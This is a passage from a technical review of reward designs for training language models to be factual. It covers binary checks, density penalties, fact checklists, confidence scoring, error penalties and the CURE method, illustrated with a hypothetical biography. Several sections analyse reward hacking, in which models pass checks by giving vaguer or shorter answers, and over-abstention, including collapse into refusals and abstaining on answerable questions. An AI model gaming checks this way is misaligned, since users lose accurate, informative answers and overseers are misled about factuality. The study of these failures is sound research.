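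*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains such a guarantee using a "filtered model", which is the starting model with every answer that fails the check removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to add up to 1. Of all the models that always pass the check, this one is closest to the original. If one passing answer was twice as likely as another in the starting model, it still is in the filtered model. As the drift penalty becomes weaker, the theoretical optimum approaches the filtered model.

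The filtered model can still be much vaguer than the original. Suppose 95 of every 100 biographies of Ilse Brandvoort are detailed and 5 are vague, and that 90% of the vague ones pass. A detailed biography with 22 independent claims, each with a 10% chance of contradiction, passes about 10% of the time. About 9.5 detailed biographies and 4.5 vague ones pass, so 32% of those that pass are vague. If each detailed biography has 44 claims, about 1% of them pass, and the vague share rises to 83%.

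The theorem holds in both cases, because each answer that passes keeps its probability relative to the others that pass. But vague answers pass more often, so they make up a larger share of the answers the model gives. The worked example showed this incentive for a single sentence, and here it applies to whole answers.

The filter may also favour the right kind of caution. If the starting model gives a wrong year 90% of the time, users are better off with "in the 1890s". But binary RAR gives the same reward to "in the 1890s", "long ago" and the correct year, so which one the trained model writes depends on what it tended to write before training.

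### "I don't know" on short questions

For short questions, the reward is 1 if the model answers correctly or says it is uncertain, and 0 if it answers wrongly. Abstaining therefore never scores worse than answering, and it scores better on average whenever the model might be wrong. If this reward were the only influence on the model, answering every question with "I don't know" would be an optimal strategy.

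Qwen3-8B did not go nearly that far. The study reports how often the model abstained after training, how often it was wrong, and how accurate it was on the questions it attempted. The other shares can be calculated from these figures. PopQA contains short factual questions about subjects of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Questions | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
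|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

After training, the model gave 44 fewer wrong answers and about two fewer correct ones per 100 PopQA questions. When it did attempt a PopQA question, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA its accuracy on attempted questions reached 60.9%, compared with 49.4% before. The training did not seem to erase knowledge. When the model had to answer every question, it scored 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly better than before training.

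The small loss of correct answers, 12% on PopQA and 9% on GPQA relative to their starting levels, is larger than the theory would predict. Filtering out wrong answers to a question cannot lower the share of correct ones, since correct answers and abstentions both survive. But the theory applies to the questions used in training, and these were new ones, so the model probably carried the habit of abstaining over to some questions it could have answered. Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar spillover when their coding model learned to say "correct" too often.

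Training settings may affect whether a model collapses into refusing everything as much as the reward does. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so unlike with binary RAR, the model has a reason to answer when it is fairly sure. But when *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained it, every run that used the released learning rate or skipped the preliminary supervised stage collapsed into refusals. KnowRL's released model abstains on most of SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions.

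In long answers, a model can abstain on some points and still answer the rest. The trained Qwen3-8B, for example, acknowledged uncertainty about particular people or facts. This is better for the reader than a vague sentence because it shows which information is missing. Binary RAR gives both the same reward, since both pass.

### What held vagueness back

The study's test of the drift penalty provides the clearest evidence that binary RAR can reward vagueness. With the penalty's coefficient β at 0.001, but not at 0.003, the answers became so short and uninformative that the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval score both fell. The study's later claim that models cannot cheat by being vague or brief therefore seems to hold only when the penalty is strong enough.

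The theorem does not explain why tripling β made such a difference. At β = 0.003, the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e^333, so at either setting the optimum is practically the filtered model. If training had reached it, the two runs should have behaved almost identically.

Dymetman suggests a reason for the difference. A real neural network usually can't match the filtered model exactly, so training can only approximate it. When the penalty is weak, training favours approximations with a higher pass rate, even if their outputs are less varied. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five possible outputs are valid. One policy stays close to the filtered model but gives an invalid output 7% of the time. Another is invalid only 2% of the time but gives the same valid output 88% of the time. With these numbers, the repetitive policy scores better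 on the training objective once β is below about 0.064.

For a language model, the repetitive policy might be one that gives nearly every question a short, safe answer. The toy example shows how lowering β can push a model towards a few reliable outputs, but it doesn't show at what β a language model would do this, since both of the study's settings are far below 0.064.

The penalty is also better at preventing strange answers than ordinary vague ones. It equals β times the drift, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. If 5% of the original model's answers are vague, a model that writes only vague answers, in the same proportions as before, has drifted by 3.0 units. At a β of 0.003 the penalty is 0.009, so the change increases the net reward if it raises the pass rate by more than 0.9 percentage points. Moving entirely to a kind of answer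 that the original model writes one time in a million would bring a penalty of 0.041, which many improvements in the pass rate would still outweigh.

By this calculation, a β of 0.003 should be too small to keep the model informative if training runs to convergence. It was enough over about 2,000 steps, so the penalty may have worked mainly by slowing the change. A longer run at the same β would test this, especially if someone measured how detailed the correct claims were throughout.

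The choice of questions may have helped too. Every training question had at least three reliable web pages about it, so there was a fair chance that a page would contradict an invented detail. The model also probably knew more about these subjects than about someone like Ilse Brandvoort. On such questions, it could realistically correct an error instead of making the claim vaguer. If the search had found nothing useful, every answer would have passed and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

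Long answers about obscure subjects would probably be harder to keep precise. The study generated eight answers to each question. If 10% of answers pass, about 43% of these groups of eight contain no passing answer, and the model learns nothing from them. If 1% pass, the figure is about 92%. When an answer in a group does pass, it is probably one of the shorter or vaguer ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

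Other studies report the same problem. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to avoid hallucinations by putting less information into their answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that all-or-nothing checks can make long answers cover fewer of the specific points they need. In its experiments, the best balance came from a reward that lowered the score for each unsupported statement without cancelling the credit for everything else.

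## Rewards that demand content: density penalties, fact checklists and reliability weights

Binary RAR gives "Ilse Brandvoort was a botanist" the same reward as a full biography, as long as nothing contradicts either. Other designs penalize omissions, either by marking down answers that say little or by checking for particular facts that a good answer should contain. *FARCA* instead changes how much each of the verifier's verdicts counts.

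### A penalty for thin answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, from Peking University and Xiaomi, uses this reward for long answers:

> R = A − 0.2 × G − 0.2 × D

A is 1 if the reference documents support every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the text is garbled or repeats itself. D is the information density penalty. A language model compares the answer with the documents and sets D to 1 if the answer is sufficient but adds no detail, 0.5 if it adds some relevant information, and 0 if it is rich and comprehensive.

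Unlike binary RAR, this reward treats missing evidence as a failure. Under the grading prompt, the judge must call a sentence unsupported unless it finds a clear excerpt that supports it, though opinions and disclaimers pass.

A bare answer can therefore earn at most 0.8 and a rich one 1. The rich answer is the better choice if its chance of passing is less than 20 percentage points lower. Suppose the bare answer is certain to pass and each extra claim has an independent 95% chance of support. The model can then add up to four claims and still score higher on average than with the bare answer, or up to two if the chance is 90%. The fern sentence's 30% chance is far too low to make it worth adding. The penalty encourages detail on subjects the model knows well, but does little to encourage it on obscure people, where the incentive to be vague is strongest.

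A refusal contains no claims, so A should be 1. The scale for D has no level for refusals, but even with the full penalty, a refusal would score 0.8, far more than a detailed biography with one unsupported sentence can score.

The published grading prompt also doesn't quite match the description of D. Under that prompt, the grader scores completeness, giving full marks for a "complete, clear, and concise explanation" and a lower mark for being too wordy. If D came from that score, a short answer with a clear explanation could avoid the penalty altogether.

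The table gives results before and after training for the version the study adopted, in which the judge checks a summary of the model's reasoning. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test and model | Answers with no unsupported claim (%) | Correct claims (%) | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document, MiMo-7B | 35.0 → 79.4 | 85.2 → 94.0 | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
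| Questions about a supplied document, Qwen3-4B | 47.1 → 79.4 | 83.6 → 93.1 | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies, MiMo-7B | 1.0 → 10.0 | 19.1 → 27.2 | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 5.0 → 44.2 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 32.0 → 51.5 | 84.7 → 91.2 | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 38.0 → 73.0 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

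Accuracy rose in all six rows, but in five of them the answers also contained fewer correct claims. The drop is most notable in the first two rows, where the model had the source document and still gave only about half as many correct claims as before. Some of that drop may be welcome concision. The exception is Qwen3-4B's biographies, which gained correct claims even though the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. Those refusals also inflate the first column of figures, because an answer without claims counts as correct.

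The study describes this brevity as reward hacking and tests two replacements for D. The first gave a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. This did not raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge still favored shorter, more accurate answers despite being told to ignore accuracy. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. It made answers longer late in training but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

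The results include no run without a density penalty, so they don't show how much D helped. The study also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty seemed to keep binary RAR's answers informative, so removing it may have contributed to the brevity. The study measured accuracy and the number of claims, but not vagueness. A model that replaced "in 1897" with "in the 1890s" would still make the same number of claims.

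### A checklist of facts to cover

With a checklist, that replacement can lower the reward. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepare a checklist for each training question from facts the model can already state. The base model, which has had no training as an assistant, answers the question. An extractor trained on Claimify's output splits the answer into claims, and a larger model checks them against Wikipedia. Another prompt then removes duplicates and less important facts from the supported claims, and the rest go on the list. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced about 38 true claims per question to 11 items.

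During training, a verifier compares each item with the policy's answer. It marks the item consistent if the answer contains its core information, contradictory if the two conflict, and missing if the answer leaves out the fact or part of its core. With C, X and M as the numbers of consistent, contradictory and missing items,

> recall = C/(C + X + M)
>
> precision = C/(C + X)

A vague answer lowers recall by leaving out facts on the list. If the list includes "Ilse Brandvoort opened Haarlem's fern garden in 1897", the sentence "She worked with plants" doesn't cover that item. Precision is unaffected because it doesn't count missing items. "She opened the garden in the 1890s" is a closer case, and it gets full credit if the verifier doesn't treat the exact year as part of the core.

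The checklist cannot judge claims that aren't on it, so Li and colleagues add a truthfulness reward. A second model, which they trained from the same base model, reads every claim in the answer and estimates the probability that it is true, without searching for evidence. The reward is the average of these probabilities. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, this model was right 83% of the time. The best-performing combination was

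> ¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness

The full reward also includes a small bonus for general quality and a penalty for answers longer than 850 tokens.

For example, suppose the list has four items and the answer makes four claims, three of which match items on the list. The fourth claim gives either the year of the opening or just "in the 1890s", and the verifier marks the vaguer version as missing. Suppose also that the truthfulness model gives the vaguer version a 95% chance of being true and estimates the exact year's chances correctly. Stating the year then raises the expected reward if the year is more than about 73% likely to be right. Without the recall term, and with weights of ⅓ on precision and ⅔ on truthfulness, that threshold would be about 97%.

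The checklist leaves out facts that the base model didn't mention, that Wikipedia didn't confirm or that were filtered out as unimportant. The fern sale would probably be one of them, so mentioning it would affect only the truthfulness average, which falls if the sale seems less likely than the other claims. A model pretrained on the auction catalogue might give the sale a high probability, even though a search would find nothing. That could help obscure truths, but Li and colleagues trained the truthfulness model without the claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted. These made up 17% of the 14B model's claims, over four times as many as the refuted ones.

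*From Refuse to Richness* partly fills this gap by drawing its list of key points for each question from the question itself and, where there is one, a reference document. The list can therefore include facts that the model would not have mentioned unprompted.

Li and colleagues varied the weights in runs that started from the 14B base model. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall on LongWiki is the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's LongFact answers to the base model's.

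| Weights on recall, precision and truthfulness | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 69.5 | 67.9 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |

Without the recall term, precision is highest but the answers contain far fewer supported claims. With only the checklist terms, the model covers more but is hardly more accurate than before training. In another comparison, which started from a fine-tuned model, a FActScore reward gave higher LongWiki precision than the checklist method (64.7% against 59.7%) but much lower recall (47.2% against 66.3%).

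These results are good evidence that the method increases coverage, but weaker evidence about vagueness. The recall in the table counts any supported claim, however general or irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that, for every method it compared that gives long answers, about two fifths of the long-form responses contained supported but irrelevant claims. The win rate may also partly reflect length, since total response length grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training.

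The closest thing to a test of vagueness is a single example. When asked who the lawyer Amal Clooney is, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the wrong birthday, Oxford college and American law school, while the trained version got all three right. Li and colleagues say the original answer contained vague descriptions and the new one is more specific. That is true of those details, but the new answer is much longer and also has vague passages, such as the statements that she "contributes to shaping legal strategies and international norms" and faces criticism "from some quarters".

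The checklist doesn't discourage such sentences. A remark about international norms probably matches no item, so recall and precision stay the same. If the truthfulness model scores the remark higher than the rest of the answer, adding it raises the reward. The length penalty limits this somewhat, but only after 850 tokens.

### Weights for how much a verdict depends on evidence

Both rewards rely on verdicts that may be wrong. *FARCA* tries to give less weight to the least reliable verdicts. This may amount to a graded form of dropping, depending on what the weight measures.

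For each fact in the model's written reasoning, a verifier produces a score h between 0 and 1, which the program converts to r = 2h − 1. The program then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and asks the verifier to score the fact again. If Δ is the size of the change in r, the reliability weight is

> w = 1/(1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2))

A verdict that changes a lot gets a weight near 1, because it evidently depended on the evidence sentence. A verdict that doesn't change gets the lowest possible weight, 0.31. In a pilot experiment, all three verifiers tested were right more often when their verdicts depended more on that sentence, so there is some basis for using the weight as a guide to accuracy.

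But w doesn't measure the verifier's uncertainty. If the verifier is undecided, h is 0.5 and r is 0, so the fact adds nothing to the total whatever its weight. The weight matters more for confident verdicts that have little to do with the evidence.

An inconclusive claim can easily get that kind of confident verdict. *FARCA* describes a negative r as a contradiction and zero as neutral. But according to the model card for its verifier, *hallucination evaluation model*, a score of 0 means the text provides no evidence for the claim. The fern sale would then get an r near −1, as if the evidence contradicted it. Removing a sentence would change little, so w would be about 0.31.

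The factual term is the average of w × r over all the facts, including those with low weights. If four supported facts each have an r of 0.9 and full weight, and the fern sale has an r of −0.9, a lower weight on the fern sale reduces its penalty.

| Treatment of the fern sale | Factual term |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.90 |
| Neutral score | 0.72 |
| *FARCA*'s weight of 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Full penalty | 0.54 |

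A false claim may get the same discount. If a newspaper contradicts the year 1894, removing the newspaper's sentence changes the verdict from "contradicted" to "no evidence", but both can score near 0. The score would then hardly change, so a well-founded rejection would get a low weight.

The same weights could penalize vague statements. "She worked with plants" might follow from almost any sentence about Ilse Brandvoort, so removing one sentence would leave h high and w low, and the statement would earn about 0.28 instead of 0.90. This resembles the emptiness test of Pham and colleagues, although *FARCA* was not designed for that purpose. A vague claim that depends on one sentence would still earn nearly full credit.

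*FARCA* also uses the weights to adjust training word by word. For words that state a fact, it replaces the answer's overall advantage, a, which is positive if the answer beat its group's average, with

> (1 − w)a + w × r × |a|

When w is low, the words' advantage depends mostly on that of the whole answer. In an answer with an advantage of 1, the words about the fern sale would still get 0.41, so training would make them somewhat more likely despite the negative verdict. Words that state no fact keep the advantage of 1. This part of the method is closer to graded dropping, because a doubtful verdict has less influence and the rest of the answer has more.

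*FARCA* raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average score on four hallucination tests from 17.9 to 25.4. Setting every weight to 1 lowered the average to 24.4, but that drop is small and each version has only one result. The tests measure truthfulness and correctness on questions, not the detail of long answers. During training, the share of the reasoning that stated matched facts rose and then levelled off, so the model didn't avoid the check by writing fewer facts. But the facts could have become vaguer without changing that share.

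The final answers had less room for vagueness because each training question, unlike a request for an open-ended biography, had a known answer. A correct reply earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so "in the 1890s" would probably be marked incorrect if the expected answer were 1897.

### One precise answer and one vague one

Suppose a user asks who Ilse Brandvoort was. The precise answer is:

> Ilse Brandvoort was a botanist from Haarlem. She opened the town's fern garden in 1897 and ran it with her sister Clara. In 1903 she sold 212 pressed ferns to a collector in Ghent.

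The vague answer is:

> Ilse Brandvoort was a botanist. She worked with plants around the turn of the century.

In this example, the evidence supports everything except the fern sale, which nobody can trace. The checklist contains the other four facts in the precise answer: her profession, her town, the opening of the garden and her work with Clara. The truthfulness model gives each of these a probability of 0.9, the fern sale 0.3 and both vague claims 0.95. *FARCA* scores the model's reasoning, so in its case the sentences appear there.

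| Reward | Precise | Precise, without the fern sale | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims supported, with density penalty | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| *FARCA*'s factual term | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.28 to 0.90 |

The first row assumes the judge finds both precise versions detailed and the vague one lacking in detail. The precise answer then loses its entire reward if it contains one untraceable sentence, and the vague answer scores much higher. Without that sentence, the density penalty puts the precise answer ahead, which binary RAR would not do.

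The checklist scores the precise answer higher even when it includes the fern sale, because the vague answer covers only one of the four items. *FARCA*'s result depends on whether the vague claims would still be supported if one evidence sentence were removed. At the upper end of the range, the vague answer ties with the precise answer that omits the fern sale and beats the one that includes it.

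However, the checklist's tolerance means that the precise answer could include four details as doubtful as the fern sale and still score slightly higher than the vague one, at 0.80 against 0.79. If those details were invented, a reader would probably be better off with the vague answer. The policy would score higher still by leaving them out, since each one lowers the truthfulness average, but only if the truthfulness model rates them as doubtful.

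## Rewards for stated confidence and for deliberately less specific claims

A checklist reward may give no credit for "in the 1890s" when the list has the exact year. But if a model has a 30% chance of getting the year right and a 90% chance of getting the decade right, the honest choice is to give the decade. A reward can also favor claims that are vaguer than the model's uncertainty justifies, such as "long ago" or "she worked with plants". Training therefore needs some way to determine how specific a claim should be.

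### Backing off until the claim is safe

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use entailment to make claims less specific in steps. For example, "the garden opened in 1897" entails "the garden opened in the 1890s", which entails "the garden opened in the nineteenth century". Each claim is true in more possible situations than the one before, so it is less likely to be wrong, and the last step is to say nothing. Their method chooses a step by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses questions with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new questions below a chosen level.

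Suppose a developer will accept a 10% error rate and has 99 questions about dates. For each question, she records how much vaguer the model must make its answer before that answer and all vaguer versions of it are true.

| Retreat needed | Questions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| None, the year is right | 60 | 60 |
| To the decade | 32 | 92 |
| To the century | 5 | 97 |
| To silence | 2 | 99 |

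The rule picks the question at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, which is in the decade row. The model then answers every new question with a decade and is right at least 90% of the time.

That guarantee applies to the average over questions from the same mix as the 99, not to questions about Ilse Brandvoort in particular. If four fifths of the questions concern famous people and the model is right on 97.5% of those, it could be right on only 60% of the obscure ones and still average 90%. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that answers stay useful. Here sixty answers lose a year that the model had right, and Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a threshold can be strict enough to leave an empty answer. A trainer who built the threshold into a reward would also have to recalibrate it as the policy changed, since the 99 answers came from the old model.

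The system Mohri and Hashimoto built deletes claims instead of making them coarser. It splits an answer by GPT-4 into claims, counts how often each recurs in five other answers to the same question, and removes those whose count is below the threshold. From a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed the birth date and birthplace, though a coarser version might have kept the decade of birth. On 50 biographies, the system removed about half the claims, and the share of answers without an error rose from roughly 25% to 80%. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the filter to reasoning, where the remaining claims must also be coherent.

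Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims by hand, accepting subjective statements and counting unverifiable claims as errors. Those labels give no reason to remove praise for Ilse's drawings, but a filter tuned on them should remove the claim about the fern sale if nobody can verify it.

### What a less specific answer gains, and what it loses

Deleting claims doesn't help when the answer is a single claim. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) make the claim less specific instead. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o group the ones that agreed. They then built a set of answers, starting with the most common one and adding the nearest alternatives. If most samples date Brexit to 2020, 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if more samples say 2016 than 2019. GPT-4o then wrote a claim meant to fit every answer in the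 set and none outside it. The more of the 100 samples the claim has to cover, the less specific it becomes.

They used half of the questions to choose the coverage and the other half to test it. Accuracy rose with coverage on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions typed into Google, and it stayed within the range guaranteed by the calibration. They also report higher accuracy than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but this comparison means little because they changed the grading prompt so that it would not penalise less specific answers. GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% comes from precise answers.

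In the paper's examples, a model fine-tuned to rewrite claims left the founding date of the United States unchanged at all three confidence levels shown. It changed Miguel Díaz's birth date from 8 May 1994 to "the year 1994" at the middle level, which seems sensible. At the highest level, it wrote that he was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate". That tells the reader almost nothing, and it isn't clear what evidence could contradict it. A model asked to be less specific without this fine-tuning often replaced names with "someone" or "something".

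Coverage describes the spread of the model's own guesses, not how much information the reader loses when a claim is less specific. A reward could account for that loss by increasing with how much a true claim narrows the possibilities. Suppose the reader knows only that the fern garden opened in one of a hundred years. The reward would then be log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for the correct year and 3.3 bits for the correct decade.

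| Claim | Chance of being right | Expected reward, one point per true claim | Expected reward, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1897. | 30% | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| It opened in the 1890s. | 90% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| It opened at some time in those hundred years. | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

A reward of one point per true claim favours the empty statement, while a reward measured in bits favours the claim that gives the decade. The reward in bits would favour the claim that gives the year if that claim had more than a 45% chance of being right. This method is similar to adding up Core's surprise weights, and both require someone to specify what the reader already knows, which is harder for a career than for a date.

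### Why "may have been involved" escapes the check

A model can also keep the precise claim and attach a probability to it. The Brier score is one way to score that probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Suppose a model makes 100 claims like the one about the fern sale, and 30 turn out to be true.

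| Wording | Score if true | Score if false | Average over 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She sold ferns to a collector in Ghent (30%)." | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| "She sold ferns to a collector in Ghent (90%)." | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| "She may have been involved in selling ferns." | none | none | none |

A single verdict is little evidence of whether a stated 30% was accurate, but a hundred verdicts can show that 30% was about right and 90% was far too high. The model gets the best average reward by stating its real chance of being right. "May have been involved" fits both outcomes, so no number of verdicts could count against it. One grader could decide that "may" means 40%, but another might choose 10%. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme make a similar complaint about "likely" and "I guess".

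### Charging for errors and not for silence

A reward can encourage the same honesty without requiring the model to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to guess because most benchmarks give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so abstaining is much better. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. Binary RAR, by contrast, gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer.

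*Only Say What You Know* derives the general rule. If a correct statement gains u₁, a false one loses u₂ and silence scores zero, the model should make any statement whose chance of being correct is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂).

Kalai and colleagues wrote their proposal for benchmarks, where a question usually has a known answer, but many claims in a long answer are never resolved. The fern sale claim has a 30% chance of support and a 10% chance of contradiction. With the same 3-point penalty, if unresolved claims score 0, it scores 0.3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as leaving it out. The break-even ratio from the worked example, q/(q + d), is 0.75 for this claim. If unresolved claims count as errors, it scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and so would an equally hard-to-find claim that no evidence could contradict.

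The penalty also doesn't determine how specific an answer must be. If the grader accepts any true answer to "When did the garden open?", a model that is 99% sure of the century would score 0.99 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 points on average for naming it. This vague answer scores higher on average than abstaining, even though the penalty makes abstaining better than a wild guess.

### CURE: a confidence for every claim

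*Think Through Uncertainty* describes CURE, a method that trains a model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Training begins with about 3,000 worked examples. VeriScore checks the claims in them, and a larger model then rewrites the confidences to be above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for the rest. A round of reinforcement learning then rewards relevant, verifiable claims that match the model's reasoning.

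The next stage uses DPO to train confidence alone. The policy writes four answers to a question, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected example. To produce the preferred example, the larger model corrects that answer's confidences and the reasons given for them. It leaves the claims unchanged, so the training doesn't reward the policy for choosing safer ones.

Only then does CURE reward accuracy, again by reinforcement learning:

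> R = sum over all claims of (z − 0.6)

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 otherwise. An answer that fails the format, relevance, verifiability or consistency checks scores −1. The reward changes the wording of the claims but not the confidence numbers. When the model answers a user, it drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 and prints the confidence beside each remaining claim.

This deduction works as an error penalty. A correct claim gains 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. With a deduction of 1, a correct claim would gain nothing, and the study found that answers became too conservative at that setting.

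One of the worked examples shows how confidence and vagueness interact. Like the example by Chen and colleagues, it concerns the deaths at a strike on the day before the Haymarket Riot. It assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. The average reward would be −0.2 for the precise claim and 0.35 for the vaguer one, and only the vaguer one would pass the 0.8 cutoff. Favoring the vaguer claim is reasonable where sources disagree about the number. But the model also learns that it can make a vaguer claim whenever it has doubts, and the reward gives it no incentive to choose the most specific version that is safe.

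The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC, also used in the MontageLie study, here measures how well confidence separates correct claims from incorrect ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Training | LongFact accuracy (%) | LongFact AUROC | Biography accuracy (%) | Biography AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.591 | 45.7 | 0.691 |
| Reward of Chen and colleagues | 79.4 | – | 47.1 | – |
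| CURE | 90.2 | 0.669 | 65.9 | 0.676 |

CURE improved accuracy a great deal, reaching 84.4% on FactBench, against 77.1% for the reward of Chen and colleagues. The results for confidence were weaker. Even after training, the model gave a correct claim higher confidence than an incorrect one only about two thirds of the time. On biographies, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 0.124 to 0.189. According to the study, the untrained model had the smaller gap because its confidence was uniformly low, which suited a model that was so often wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the trained model's stated confidence on biographies any more trustworthy.

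The accuracy comparison isn't quite equal either, because VeriScore's extractor split the other models' answers into claims, whereas CURE's policy supplied its own list. The policy therefore also controlled how finely to split the claims and how much detail to put in each. On a separate benchmark with lists of expected facts, CURE's recall was competitive with the untrained model's. This makes it unlikely that CURE omits facts wholesale, though a slightly less specific claim might still match an expected fact.

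### Calibration-aware generation and the rerun of two rewards

*Only Say What You Know* has the model state its confidence while reasoning, but not in the answer. Its method, calibration-aware generation, doesn't maximise a factuality reward. A reasoning model first answers about 5,000 questions, and VeriScore scores each sentence of the reasoning by the share of its claims that are supported. Sentences above a threshold are labelled "reliable", those below it "unreliable", and those with no factual content "nonverifiable".

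GPT-5 then revises each final answer. It may take facts only from reliable sentences, must "downweight, soften, or omit" whatever depends on unreliable ones, and may not add anything new. In a check of 1,000 answers, revision raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to imitate both the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. Smaller models then go through distillation, in which they write their own answers and learn to match a larger trained model's predictions word by word.

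The study also trained models with the VeriScore reward of Chen and colleagues and with binary RAR. The table gives averages over five sets of questions. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a target K, and F1 is the average F1@K across answers.

| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Recall | F1 | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
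| Abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware, imitation only | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |
| Calibration-aware, with distillation | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 | – | – | – |

Calibration-aware generation raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points, while the two rewards raised it by less than 3. On Llama, the two rewards instead raised recall by about 13 points. Their F1 scores were within a point of each other, although one penalises inconclusive claims and the other does not.

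The rewards seem to have done much less here than in their original studies, so these results don't show that this choice is unimportant. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, binary RAR brought Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies to about 54%. In this rerun, precision went from 30.7% to 29.6%. A short run, a strong drift penalty, or different training questions could produce so small a change. The comparison is decent evidence that the new method works, but weak evidence about how good the two rewards can be.

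The recall figures may also make calibration-aware generation look better than it is. Its answers with Qwen3-8B were 63% shorter than the untrained model's. If the number of claims per word stayed the same, the number of supported claims would have fallen by more than half, yet recall fell by only 3 to 6 points. Recall counts supported claims only up to K, so when K is 25, an answer that drops from 60 supported claims to 30 loses no recall. Some of the missing text was surely padding. But the instruction to "soften" doubtful material also encourages vaguer wording, and precision and recall score "in 1897" and "in the 1890s" the same if both have support.

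The labels control what the model writes. Switching unreliable labels to reliable ones in the reasoning made answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. But the final answer doesn't show the labels, so readers can't distinguish a fact that barely passed the threshold from a certain one, whereas CURE prints its confidence numbers.

### When the search settles nothing

Both methods learn confidence from VeriScore's labels, so they have the same problem with inconclusive claims. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of 100 claims, and the search results support 40, contradict 10 and are inconclusive for the other 50.

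| Treatment of the 50 | Apparent accuracy | Verdict on the stated 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 80% | too cautious |
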